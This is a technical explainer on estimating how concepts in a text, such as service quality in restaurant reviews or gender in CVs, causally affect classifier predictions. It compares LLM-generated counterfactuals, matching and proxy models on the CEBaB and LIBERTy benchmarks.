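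Toker and colleagues compared four prompts for rewriting CVs with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

1. Change one concept and leave everything else alone.
2. Change it and keep the listed confounders fixed.
3. Do the same, but also list the mediators that may need to change.
4. Change it, given a list of all the concepts and a warning that some may need adjusting.

The first prompt, which holds mediators fixed, had the largest errors. The second and fourth prompts did slightly better than the third, which the researchers call the best, so naming the mediators didn't clearly help.

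A language model also can't infer from a prompt how strongly one concept affects another. In Toker and colleagues' simulated interviews with nurses, changing a nurse from female to male adds 0.3 to a score, which a formula then rounds to give the nurse's licence type. Whether this changes the licence depends on random noise in each nurse's score. To write the correct counterfactual, the language model would need both the formula and the nurse's noise.

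### Choosing a real text instead

Matching searches a pool of real texts for one that has the target value of the concept and is otherwise as similar as possible to the original. To estimate the effect of better service on the lobster review, it might select "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." The classifier then rates both reviews. A real review can't contain a language model's mistakes, but it has a different writer and describes a different dinner. Methods differ in how they measure similarity.

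Approx, which Abraham and colleagues introduced with their restaurant benchmark, uses classifiers to predict the other concepts' labels and picks at random among the candidates whose labels all agree. An exact match becomes harder to find as the number of concepts grows. If each concept has three possible values, the other concepts' labels can combine in 27 ways when there are four concepts in total and 2,187 ways when there are eight. Toker and colleagues therefore allow one disagreement when no exact match exists.

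They also propose ConVecs, which joins the predicted probabilities for all the concepts into one vector and picks the candidates with the highest cosine similarity. This uses information that Approx discards. For example, two reviews with 0.99 and 0.55 probabilities of praising the food may get the same label, but ConVecs treats them as different.

Both methods try to match all the other concepts, including any mediators. If slow service makes the food worse, they compare reviews of equally good food and so miss the part of the total effect that passes through food. To estimate the total effect, the user would have to leave food out of the match.

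Other methods compare embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. The embeddings may come from a general language model or from a sentence encoder trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. These methods need no labels for the other concepts, but they don't distinguish confounders from irrelevant details. For the lobster review, such a method might choose a review of another lobster dinner with friendly waiters but ugly decor over the pizza review, because the mention of lobster makes the texts more similar.

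An encoder fine-tuned to predict the rating should focus on details that matter for the task, but it may place reviews with similar ratings close together. For a four-star review, the nearest review with friendly service could then be another four-star review with worse food, and the estimated effect of service would be zero. Gat and colleagues found that this kind of encoder did about as badly as random matching on restaurant reviews, but in tests by Toker and colleagues it did best of all the methods.

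Propensity matching pairs texts that have a similar estimated probability of having the target value. It works poorly when the estimate comes from a classifier that reads the whole text. Such a classifier might give the lobster review a 0.02 probability of praising the service, and most of the candidates more than 0.95. The closest candidate is then the one whose praise is hardest to detect, regardless of what it says about the food or decor. Nearly the same candidate would be matched to every review that clearly complains about service. Gat and colleagues found that propensity matching did slightly worse than choosing a match at random.

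### Training an embedding on the causal graph

Gat and colleagues train a separate encoder for each concept they want to explain, so that similarity reflects the causal graph. For every training review, they build four sets of texts. These are their examples for changing the service in the lobster review from negative to positive:

| Set | Example | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | Service only |
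| Valid matches | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." | Service, plus wording and details |
| Misspecified counterfactuals | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." | The decor is missing, and service is unchanged |
| Misspecified matches | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." | Several concepts |

ChatGPT writes the first and third sets. The other two contain real reviews, sorted by their predicted concept labels.

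The encoder should rank the sets in the order of the table. A valid match ranks above a misspecified counterfactual because the counterfactual changes the wrong concept, even though it shares most of the original's words. A misspecified counterfactual ranks above a misspecified match because it keeps the writer's style.

Training uses a contrastive loss, which is small when the encoder places a review closer to a text from the preferred set than to one from the other set. With one text from each, it is

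$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+e^{s_-/\tau}}$$

where *s*₊ and *s*₋ are the cosine similarities to the preferred and the other text, and *τ* = 0.1 controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the loss is 0.13. If they are the other way round, it is 2.13. Four sets form six pairs, and the full objective adds one such loss for each pair.

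Generated counterfactuals are useful in training because they keep the original's style and length. Approx ignores both when choosing a match. If the classifier gives long reviews lower ratings, a match of a different length adds error to the effect estimated for that review. These errors average out over many reviews if length is unrelated to service, but explaining a single review requires a match with a similar style.

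The elaborate objective made little difference with the original pool of reviews, where leaving out any one set barely changed the error. The objective mattered when Gat and colleagues added human-written or misspecified counterfactuals to the pool. A user with a few hundred ordinary reviews may therefore gain more from finding better candidates than from refining the objective.

### Averaging over several matches

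Any single match has its own peculiarities, such as a word the classifier dislikes. Top-K matching reduces their influence by averaging the predictions for the *K* most similar candidates:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}_f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(m_i) - f(x)$$

If the errors of *K* matches are independent and average zero, the variance of their average falls in proportion to 1/*K*. But each further match is less similar to the original, so the average gradually becomes biased. Suppose a single match has a random error of 0.6 stars and each match adds 0.005 stars to the bias of the average. The typical error of the average is then √(0.36/*K* + (0.005*K*)²), which is 0.60 stars with one match, 0.17 with 20 and 0.50 with 100.

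Gat and colleagues observed this pattern when they used their causal embedding to explain DistilBERT. The error fell until about 20 matches, then rose, and at 100 it was back to its level with a single match. In the extreme case, *K* includes every review in the pool that praises the service. Averaging the estimates over all the reviews that complain about the service then gives the plain difference between the two groups, which mixes the effects of food and service.

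Averaging over several generated texts also helps, because they phrase the change differently, but it can't remove an error they all share. If a language model always turns a rude waiter into the best waiter the diner has ever met, averaging a hundred rewrites will overestimate the effect as much as using one.

### The cost of generation and matching

Gat and colleagues timed the methods on texts of 50 tokens. The table gives their results in seconds.

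| Method | One text, one counterpart | One text, 100 counterparts | 100 texts, one counterpart each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, instructions only | 2.45 | 4.47 | 245 |
| Fine-tuned T5 | 0.84 | 3.09 | 84 |
| Approx | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.95 |
| Causal embedding | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The matching method is reported to be up to 1,000 times faster than generation. For 100 texts, it is about 900 times faster than ChatGPT and 300 times faster than T5. However, the generators' times for 100 texts are 100 times their times for one, while the matching method processes all 100 together. For one text, matching is about 80 times faster than ChatGPT and 28 times faster than T5. Sending many requests to a language model at once would narrow the gap for large batches.

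Speed matters most when each new text needs an immediate explanation. For a fixed set of test reviews, a user can generate the counterfactuals once and reuse them for every classifier. Generation also needs little or no labelled data, whereas matching needs a pool of texts labelled for the treated concept. But using a commercial language model may mean sending private texts to another company, which could rule out such a model for medical records.

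### Training a model to imitate the classifier

Instead of finding a second text for each new review, one can train a second network to predict how the classifier would respond to it. Wu, D’Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations*, do this with a network *P* that learns from the explained model *f* by minimising a weighted sum of two losses:

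$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mimic}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\,P(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde x_{c'}),\,P(x;\,t_{c'})\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first loss trains *P* to give the same prediction as *f* for the original review. For the second loss, the researchers append a special token *t* to the review, with a meaning such as "service becomes positive", and train *P* to give *f*'s prediction for the counterfactual. The explained model doesn't change during this training.

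Once *P* is trained, explaining the lobster review requires only the review and the token. The training counterfactuals can be human edits or real reviews that agree on every other concept, the kind of match Approx finds. Any systematic errors in these pairs therefore carry over to *P*. Training on many pairs should reduce the effect of their random differences, much as averaging over several matches does.

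A second version inserts the new concept value inside the network. It runs *P* on an unrelated review that praises the service, copies a chosen part of the resulting internal representation into the run on the original review, and trains *P* so that its output matches the prediction of *f* for the counterfactual. The copied part is the only source of information about the new value, so training concentrates the service information there. The do-intervention of Guerner and colleagues also takes concept information from another text, but this version trains the network to make the transfer work.

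Each explained model needs its own proxy, which Gat and colleagues consider a major disadvantage. An auditor comparing ten hiring classifiers would have to train ten proxies and retrain one whenever its classifier changed, whereas a single set of rewritten CVs would work for all ten classifiers.

The proxy can also mispredict the classifier's output. For example, it may miss the classifier's unusual response to a rare phrase that was absent from the proxy's training data. Generation and matching avoid this problem because they run the classifier itself on the second text, though that text may be imperfect. Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy in place of the original, because its predictions are about as accurate and it can be used to explain its own predictions well. That would remove the mismatch, but the explanations would then describe the proxy rather than the original classifier.

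### The order-faithfulness theorem

Gat and colleagues argue that an explanation should at least rank concepts correctly. For two changes of concept, *C*₁ and *C*₂, they call a method *S* order-faithful if

$$\mathbb{E}[S(f,C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(f,C_2)] \iff \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_1) > \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_2)$$

The expectation is over random samples of texts. The scores needn't equal the effects, as long as they come in the same order.

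They prove that any method based on approximate counterfactuals is order-faithful, whatever process produced the texts. They also prove that a non-causal method, which uses only the texts, their predictions and their values of the treated concept, can fail to be order-faithful after a small change to that process.

The first part follows almost directly from the definition of an approximate counterfactual:

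$$f(\tilde x_{c'}) = f(x_{c'}) + \epsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\epsilon] = 0$$

Here *x* with subscript *c′* is the true counterfactual. Because the errors average zero, the average prediction for the approximate texts equals the average prediction under the intervention. The estimated average effect therefore equals CaCE, apart from sampling noise, and the rankings match.

The proof of the second part adds a hidden confounder. Suppose every review that complains about service also mentions plastic menus, and no other review does. A classifier that penalises complaints and one that penalises plastic menus could then give identical predictions for every existing review. A method that uses only those reviews and predictions must explain both classifiers the same way, even though service affects only one of them.

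In the proof, the effect of *C*₁ exceeds that of *C*₂ by some amount *d*. A new classifier adds 2*d* to its output when *C*₁ has its old value and subtracts 2*d* when the hidden variable has the value that always accompanies it. These cancel in all observed texts. But changing *C*₁ alone removes only the first, which lowers its effect by 2*d* and reverses the ranking. (The published formula has the two signs the wrong way round, which would raise the effect instead. Swapping them repairs the proof.)

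### Do real approximations meet the condition?

The theorem assumes that errors average to zero, and neither generation nor matching guarantees this. A matcher with a general embedding uses only the texts, their predictions and their service labels, so it also fits the paper's definition of a non-causal method. In the plastic menu example, every candidate review that praises the service lacks plastic menus, so the matcher's estimate for service includes the menus' effect. More candidates from the same source wouldn't help. A language model could write the missing review, with a friendly waiter and plastic menus, if it kept the menus unchanged.

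Generated texts can also make a ranking of concepts wrong. Suppose the true effects of better service and better ambiance are 0.7 and 0.8 stars, but a language model praises waiters too strongly, which adds 0.2 to the estimate for service. Service then appears to matter more than ambiance, at 0.9 stars. The ranking stays correct only if the difference between the two biases is too small to close the gap between the true effects, so concepts with similar effects are the easiest to rank wrongly.

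The size of the error also depends on the classifier. If a language model adds ten words to every review it rewrites, this causes no error for a classifier that ignores length, but it causes a consistent error for one that gives longer reviews lower scores. The same set of rewritten texts can therefore produce a correct ranking of concepts for one classifier and a wrong ranking for another.

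## CEBaB: tests against human-edited restaurant reviews

Measuring these errors requires reviews that already have good counterfactuals. Abraham and colleagues paid people to write them for their benchmark, CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark). The reference effect is the difference between a classifier's prediction for a review and its prediction for the human-edited version. An explanation method has to estimate that difference without seeing the edited version.

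### How people edited the reviews

The researchers started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking website OpenTable. They gave each crowdworker a review and a goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative or removing any opinion of the service, and asked them to leave everything else unchanged. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text's opinion of food, service, ambiance and noise as positive, negative or unknown, and five workers gave it a star rating. A label counts if at least three of the five agree. By that rule, 99% of the edits achieved their goal, and 88% of the texts have an agreed star rating.

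The benchmark scores methods on edit pairs. These are two texts that come from the same original and differ in the label of only one concept. The full dataset contains these numbers of pairs:

| Concept | Complaint and praise | Complaint and silence | Praise and silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 898 | 1,316 | 1,291 |
| Service | 851 | 857 | 938 |
| Ambiance | 947 | 585 | 472 |
| Noise | 1,145 | 208 | 260 |

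All versions of a review are in the same data split, so no classifier is trained on one version and tested on another. The larger of the two training sets has 11,728 texts, including the edits. The smaller has 1,755 texts, only one from each group of related versions. Abraham and colleagues trained the models to be explained on the smaller set, because a model trained on both a review and its edits could learn the effect of each concept directly from the pairs.

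### How reliable the edits are

Some edits change more than the labeled aspect. In one pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" becomes "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" This edit is labeled as removing a complaint about ambiance, but it reversed the verdict on the whole visit, and the rating rose from one star to five. In another pair, the worker had to add a complaint about noise to a remark that the place was a hotel restaurant. The new version calls it an extremely loud restaurant and no longer mentions the hotel.

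Two workers can also achieve the same goal in different ways. The dataset contains 176 pairs of edits made to the same review with the same goal. Most of these pairs received star ratings within one star of each other, so the reference is reasonably stable but not exact, and a method that produced a perfect edit could still get a nonzero error. Running the explained models on these pairs would show how much error to expect between two good edits, and therefore how low a score can realistically go. Toker and colleagues avoid this noise by generating their counterfactuals from a known causal model.

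### Three ways to measure the error

The reference effect *y* and the estimate *ŷ* are vectors with one entry per class, such as the changes in the probabilities of one to five stars. Abraham and colleagues compare them with three distances:

$$\mathrm{L2} = \lVert y-\hat y\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{NormDiff} = \big|\,\lVert y\rVert-\lVert\hat y\rVert\,\big|, \qquad \mathrm{Cosine} = 1-\frac{y\cdot\hat y}{\lVert y\rVert\,\lVert\hat y\rVert}$$

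The bars stand for the length of a vector. The norm difference compares only the sizes of the two effects, the cosine distance compares only their directions, and L2 reflects both. The table shows the distances for three possible estimates, using a hypothetical three-class classifier with a reference effect of (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3).

| Estimate | L2 | Norm difference | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
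| (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.283 | 0.265 | 0.039 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.510 | 0.510 | undefined |
| (0.4, −0.1, −0.3) | 1.020 | 0 | 2 |

The first estimate has nearly the right direction but is only about half as large as it should be. The last gets the sign of every change wrong but still has a perfect norm difference, so neither of the two narrower distances is safe to use alone.

With generation and matching, the estimated effect and the reference effect both subtract the classifier's prediction for the original review. That prediction cancels out, so the L2 distance between the two effects is the distance between the classifier's predictions for the generated or matched review and for the human edit.

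The benchmark averages these distances over individual reviews, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. A method can therefore estimate every average effect correctly and still score badly.

### TCAV and ConceptSHAP

The 2022 comparison included CONEXP, the S-Learner, INLP, CausaLM, the Approx matching baseline and two methods that were new to this kind of test.

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how sensitive a classifier is to a direction in its representation. It first trains a linear classifier to separate representations of texts that contain the concept from those of texts that don't. The direction at right angles to the boundary is the concept vector *v*. TCAV then calculates how fast each class score rises as the representation *h* moves along *v*:

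$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k(x) = \nabla f_k(h)\cdot v$$

The original method reports the share of texts for which this slope is positive. Abraham and colleagues instead squash the slope itself to between −1 and 1 and treat it as a change in probability. But a slope describes the effect of a tiny step, not one as large as turning a complaint into praise. Their concept vector also separates reviews that express any opinion of the service from reviews that express none, so praise and complaints are on the same side of the boundary.

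ConceptSHAP, published in 2020 by Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues, divides the credit for a prediction among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It adds the concepts one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages over all possible orders. Suppose the only concepts are food and service, and the probability of five stars is 0.20 with neither, 0.50 with food alone, 0.30 with service alone and 0.70 with both. Service adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its share is 0.15.

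To predict from only some of the concepts, ConceptSHAP keeps the part of the representation that lies along their concept vectors and trains a small network to map it back to a representation the classifier's head can use. With all four concepts, each classifier kept more than 90% of its accuracy above chance.

### The 2022 results

These are the scores for a BERT classifier that predicts one to five stars. The random method subtracts one random set of probabilities from another.

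| Method | L2 | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues concluded that Approx, their simple baseline, best captured both direction and size. It has the lowest norm difference and ties with INLP on cosine distance, since the gap of 0.02 is smaller than INLP's variation between training runs. However, the S-Learner is better on L2.

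How well INLP estimates the direction of an effect also depends on the model being explained. Its cosine distance was 0.58 for RoBERTa but 1.00, no better than random, for GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. For GPT-2, the S-Learner matched or beat Approx on all three distances.

ConceptSHAP's cosine distance of 1.11 is worse than random, and the order of subtraction may explain it. The printed formula is the prediction with the concept minus the prediction without it, but the effect of removing a concept is the reverse. Reversing a vector changes a cosine distance of *d* to 2 − *d*, so flipping the signs would give 0.89, which is still poor but better than random.

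The ranking changes again when the classifier only has to separate positive from negative reviews. For BERT, Approx then had a lower L2 than the S-Learner (0.19 compared with 0.31), but its cosine distance rose to 0.75, higher than the S-Learner's 0.66. With two classes, when one probability rises, the other falls by the same amount, so the cosine distance is 0 if the sign of the effect is right and 2 if it is wrong. An average of 0.75 means that Approx had the wrong sign for more than a third of the pairs. Many of these mistakes probably involved tiny effects, since they added little to the L2.

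### Comparison with an estimate of zero

A method that always estimated an effect of zero would be useless but would still get a respectable L2 score. CausaLM's results for an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, show roughly what that score would be. In the five-star task, its L2 and norm difference were both 0.76 and its cosine distance was 1.00, the pattern expected from estimates close to zero. Approx did worse, with an L2 of 0.86, and only the S-Learner did better, at 0.73.

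TCAV's scores for BERT have a similar pattern and suggest that its estimates were very small and that the reference effects had an average length of about 0.8. If so, always estimating zero would have been about as accurate on L2 as Approx, INLP and CONEXP, and only slightly less accurate than the S-Learner.

Approx scores badly on L2 because a single matched review gives a noisy estimate. The S-Learner's estimates are less noisy but tend to be the wrong size for a particular review, so Approx beats it on norm difference. Someone who wants to compare average effects may prefer a noisy method without a consistent bias, but these scores don't measure whether a method's bias is consistent.

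### What each method knew

The methods in the 2022 comparison also received different amounts of information about each test case:

| Method | Knows the concept's new value | Uses labels for all concepts | Access to the explained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | Yes | Yes | Predictions |
| S-Learner | Yes | Yes | Predictions |
| CONEXP | Yes | No | Predictions |
| TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP | No | No | Internal weights |
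| CausaLM | No | No | Training procedure |

The BERT model that predicted the labels for the first two methods was fairly accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.87 (averaged over the labels, on a scale from 0 to 1). Knowing the new value is a large advantage, because a method that doesn't know it has to return the same estimate for the lobster review whether the rude waiter becomes friendly or is removed from the text.

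Each concept can be positive, negative or unmentioned, so an edit can change it in six ways. INLP and CausaLM are designed to estimate only the two that remove any mention of the concept. When an edit turns praise into a complaint or the reverse, erasing the concept usually moves the prediction in the right direction but not far enough. When the original review doesn't mention the concept, there is nothing to erase, but the edit adds an opinion that can change the prediction a great deal. This may explain why INLP estimated the direction of effects well for BERT and RoBERTa but estimated their size badly.

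A fairer test of erasure would use only the edits that remove all mention of an aspect from a review. The published averages combine all six types of change, so they show that erasure is a poor general-purpose estimator, but not how well it estimates the effect of removing an aspect.

CausaLM had further disadvantages. It was designed to estimate average effects, and Abraham and colleagues adapted it to individual reviews by leaving out the averaging. It also controlled only for the concept most correlated with the treated one.

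### Learning from pairs of reviews

None of these methods used the edited reviews for training. Later in 2022, Wu and colleagues did so for their causal proxy models, which learn to predict how the explained model would respond to a counterfactual. They trained the proxies on either 19,684 pairs with human edits or, more cheaply, 74,574 pairs of matched reviews.

They also tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which wrote a counterfactual for each test review after seeing example pairs in its prompt. The table shows the results for BERT. The proxy has two versions: "token" receives the new concept value as an extra token in the text, and "swap" receives it as a piece of internal representation copied from another review.

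| Method | Pairs used | L2 | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2022 score on each distance | None | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Human edits | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | Matched reviews | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Proxy, token | Matched reviews | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Proxy, swap | Matched reviews | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3 | Human edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
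| Proxy, token | Human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Proxy, swap | Human edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The proxies with matched reviews learned from the same kind of pair that Approx uses, but their L2 was about 0.2 lower than Approx's 0.81. Training on many pairs probably averages out much of the noise.

Human edits improved the scores much more. With only a few of them in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well as a proxy trained on all 19,684 pairs. For the LSTM it did better, with an L2 of 0.49 compared with 0.52 and 0.54 for the proxies. When its examples were matched reviews, GPT-3 presumably imitated them and changed more than the concept.

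Wu and colleagues argue that the proxies succeed because of their training objective rather than extra data, since the S-Learner hardly improved when given the same pairs. This is weak evidence because the S-Learner uses only the concept labels of each text, so it can't learn from changes in wording.

The same group of crowdworkers also wrote the human edits in both the training data and the test. A method trained on these edits can learn the workers' habits, such as how strongly they tend to praise a waiter when asked to make the service positive. Abraham and colleagues checked whether individual workers had a recognisable style. A classifier was right 14% of the time about which of the ten most prolific workers had written a text, compared with 10% for guessing. This rules out a strong individual style, but not habits that most workers share. An auditor whose counterfactuals come from another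 source should expect a smaller improvement.

The two BERT proxies trained on matched reviews predicted the star rating about as well as the original BERT, with macro-F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the original.

### Generated texts and matched reviews

In 2023, Gat and colleagues compared generation with matching as ways to explain five models. Three were DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa. The other two were Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which predicted the ratings from a prompt without any training on reviews. The scores below are averages of all three distances over the five models.

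| Method | One counterpart | Ten counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT with instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Causal embedding | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| General RoBERTa embedding | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| General sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Sentence encoder tuned to predict ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
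| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Propensity matching | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Generation had roughly half the error of the best matching method. ChatGPT, given only instructions, did almost as well as T5 trained on the human edits, so most of the advantage of generation can't come from imitating the crowdworkers.

Matching depends on the pool of candidates, which here was half of a training set of 1,463 reviews. When the researchers added the human edits to the pool, the causal embedding's error fell from 0.52 to 0.09. The embedding can therefore usually find a very good match if there is one, but a small pool of ordinary reviews rarely contains one. A company with millions of reviews could expect a smaller gap between matching and generation.

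Averaging over more reviews helped about as much as choosing them well. Averaging ten random matches gave an error of 0.54, lower than the 0.58 for a single match from Approx. With ten matches, the causal embedding's advantage over random choice fell from 0.14 to 0.08. This suggests that much of a single match's error is noise rather than bias from confounding. CEBaB may also be a mild test of confounding, because its smaller training set includes edited reviews, and the edits weaken the natural correlation between food and service.

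Gat and colleagues report that averaging over several counterparts improved every method, which is true of the combined scores in the table but not of every distance. For BERT, using ten matches lowered the causal embedding's L2 from 0.70 to 0.63 but raised its norm difference from 0.39 to 0.41. Averaging smooths the predictions, which tends to make the estimated effect too small.

Methods with the same combined score can also make different errors. Random matching and the encoder tuned to predict ratings both score 0.66 with one match, but for BERT the tuned encoder had a lower L2 distance (0.82 compared with 0.96) and a higher cosine distance (0.79 compared with 0.62). The tuned encoder tends to choose reviews with a similar rating, so its estimates are small and their direction is unreliable. Random matching gives larger, noisier estimates whose direction is correct more often.

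### Replacing the concept in the representation

Methods that replace a concept's value inside the representation avoid erasure's main handicap on CEBaB, because they can target praise, a complaint or no mention of the concept. Guerner and colleagues report that adding their do-intervention to INLP and to LEACE improved both methods' estimates of causal effects on the benchmark. The improvement alone doesn't show that their causal account is right, because the intervention also uses the new concept value, which plain erasure ignores, and averages the classifier's output over many donor texts, which reduces noise.

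In 2024, Lemberger and Saillenfest compared their counterfactual representations with Approx. The model they explained was a logistic regression on vectors from a BERT model that was already trained on the rating task, which they then froze. One version of their method used three values for a concept (praised, criticized or not mentioned), and the other used only the first two.

| Method | L2 | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
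|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Counterfactual representation, two values | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Counterfactual representation, three values | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.41 |

They conclude that their representations estimate individual effects better than Approx does. The three-value version is better on L2 and norm difference, but its L2 improvement is no larger than the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.14). Neither version improves on Approx's cosine distance, and all three cosine distances are closer to what a random direction would give than to what a correct one would.

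Lemberger and Saillenfest also estimated average effects, measured in stars, which are mostly missing from the other CEBaB comparisons. Each cell gives the reference effect from human edits, followed by the estimate from counterfactual representations.

| Concept | Complaint to praise | Complaint to silence | Praise to silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 / 2.15 | 0.93 / 0.86 | −0.81 / −0.57 |
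| Service | 1.36 / 2.02 | 0.84 / 0.85 | −0.42 / −0.37 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 / 1.73 | 0.76 / 1.15 | −0.45 / −0.33 |
| Noise | 0.73 / 0.53 | 0.46 / 0.20 | −0.19 / −0.24 |

They describe the two sets of numbers as well aligned. Every estimate has the correct sign, and the four concepts are in the right order when a complaint turns into praise. But for that change, the estimates are almost 50% too high for service and 40% too high for ambiance. Confounding with food would cause errors in this direction. When a complaint disappears, ambiance has the largest estimated effect, although food has the largest reference effect. An auditor could use these averages to see which concepts matter a lot, but not to rank concepts with similar effects.

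### Which scores can be compared

These results can't be put into one ranking because they come from different experiments. For example, counterfactual representations have an L2 of 0.71, but this doesn't show that they are better than the S-Learner (0.74) or almost the same as the causal embedding (0.70 for BERT).

Approx was tested in several of the studies, so its scores help to show how much the experiments differ. For BERT, its L2 was 0.81, its cosine distance 0.61 and its norm difference 0.44 in the original comparison, and 0.81, 0.58 and 0.45 in the experiments of Gat and colleagues. These scores are close, even though Gat and colleagues used a different pool of reviews and weighted the 24 possible changes equally. With Lemberger and Saillenfest's frozen BERT, Approx had a cosine distance of 0.83. Something about that experiment made the direction of an effect much harder to estimate,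 so Lemberger and Saillenfest's scores are comparable only with one another.

The safest comparison between papers is between the original results and those of Wu and colleagues, who explained the same publicly released classifiers. The two papers report the same S-Learner scores for BERT to two decimal places.

Error scores for different explained models aren't comparable, even within one paper. The S-Learner's L2 error was 0.78 for RoBERTa and 0.60 for GPT-2, possibly because GPT-2's predictions changed less when people edited the reviews. If a classifier responds weakly to every concept, even an estimate of zero has a low error. Dividing each error by the error of a zero estimate would make the scores easier to compare.

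Not all recent papers that use CEBaB test explanations of a classifier. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses the reviews to test models that first predict the four concepts and then infer the rating from them. Its results can't be compared with the error distances above because they depend on how well those models predict the labels.

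## LIBERTy: tests against counterfactuals from a known causal model

The accuracy of CEBaB's reference effects depends on the quality of the crowdworkers' edits. LIBERTy, the 2026 benchmark from Toker and colleagues, replaces those edits with texts generated by a process whose every step the researchers know. They write down a structural causal model, a causal graph with an equation for each variable, and a language model turns the resulting concept values into a text. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, recompute everything that depends on it, and have the language model write the text again.

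### How the benchmark makes a text

Each equation calculates a concept's value from its causes and a random noise term. For the CVs, the equations first draw a person's gender, race and age, then calculate education, work experience and other concepts. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the concept values, but not the graph, and writes a personal statement of about 300 words.

Language models normally choose each word partly at random. The researchers could not hold this randomness fixed between a text and its counterfactual, so they set GPT-4o to always give the same output for the same input. Texts generated this way all sound alike, so each prompt also includes a persona and a template to vary them. The persona gives the writer a motive for choosing the job, a professional skill and a family anecdote. The template is an outline based on a real personal statement. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produced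 990 personas and 1,235 templates for the CVs.

### One CV and its counterfactual

Suppose the model has drawn a Black woman aged 41. Her codes are *R* = 0 for race, *A* = 1 for the middle age group and *G* = 0 for gender. The table shows the published equations applied to her, with made-up noise values, and then to the same person as a man (*G* = 1). Each result is rounded to the nearest allowed value.

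| Variable | Equation | Noise | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education (*E*) | 0.4(*R* + *A* + *G*) + noise | 0.75 | 1.15: bachelor's | 1.55: master's |
| Work experience (*W*) | 0.5*A* + 0.3*E* + noise | 0.10 | 0.90: 6–10 years | 1.20: 6–10 years |
| Socioeconomic status (*S*) | 0.45*E* + 0.25*A* + noise | 0.20 | 0.90: medium | 1.35: medium |
| Volunteering (*V*) | 0.2*E* + 0.3*S* + noise | −0.30 | 0.20: no | 0.40: no |
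| Certificates (*C*) | 0.15(*E* + *W*) + noise | 0.10 | 0.40: no | 0.55: yes |
| Quality (the label) | 0.3(*E* + *V* + *C* + *W*) + noise | −0.15 | 0.45: not recommended | 1.05: potential hire |

The calculation follows Pearl's three steps for a counterfactual:

1. Abduction finds the noise values behind the original. With real texts someone would have to infer them, but here the researchers recorded them.
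2. Action sets gender to male.
3. Prediction recomputes the other variables with the old noise. GPT-4o then writes a new CV from the new values, the same persona and the same template.

The reference effect is a total effect, because changing the gender also changes the master's degree and the certificates. A rewrite that only turned "woman" into "man" would leave both unchanged. These equations don't describe real applicants and don't need to, because the benchmark measures how a classifier responds to texts, whatever process produced them.

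### What else changes between the two texts

LIBERTy calls its reference effects exact, and they are exact for this writing process. But GPT-4o writes the second text from scratch, so its wording can change in ways unrelated to the concept. In one published pair, a digital marketer's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium. Both CVs describe how she paused a family dinner to explain a new testing strategy, but only the second claims that she has led teams and raised client engagement. None of the listed concepts accounts for this difference.

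The claim about leading teams could easily change a hiring classifier's output, and LIBERTy would count that change as an effect of socioeconomic status. No explanation method could predict the change from the original CV. Such accidental effects should mostly cancel in an average over many CVs, but they limit the accuracy of an estimate for a single CV. Regenerating texts after a trivial change to the prompts, such as reordering the concepts, would show how large this limit is.

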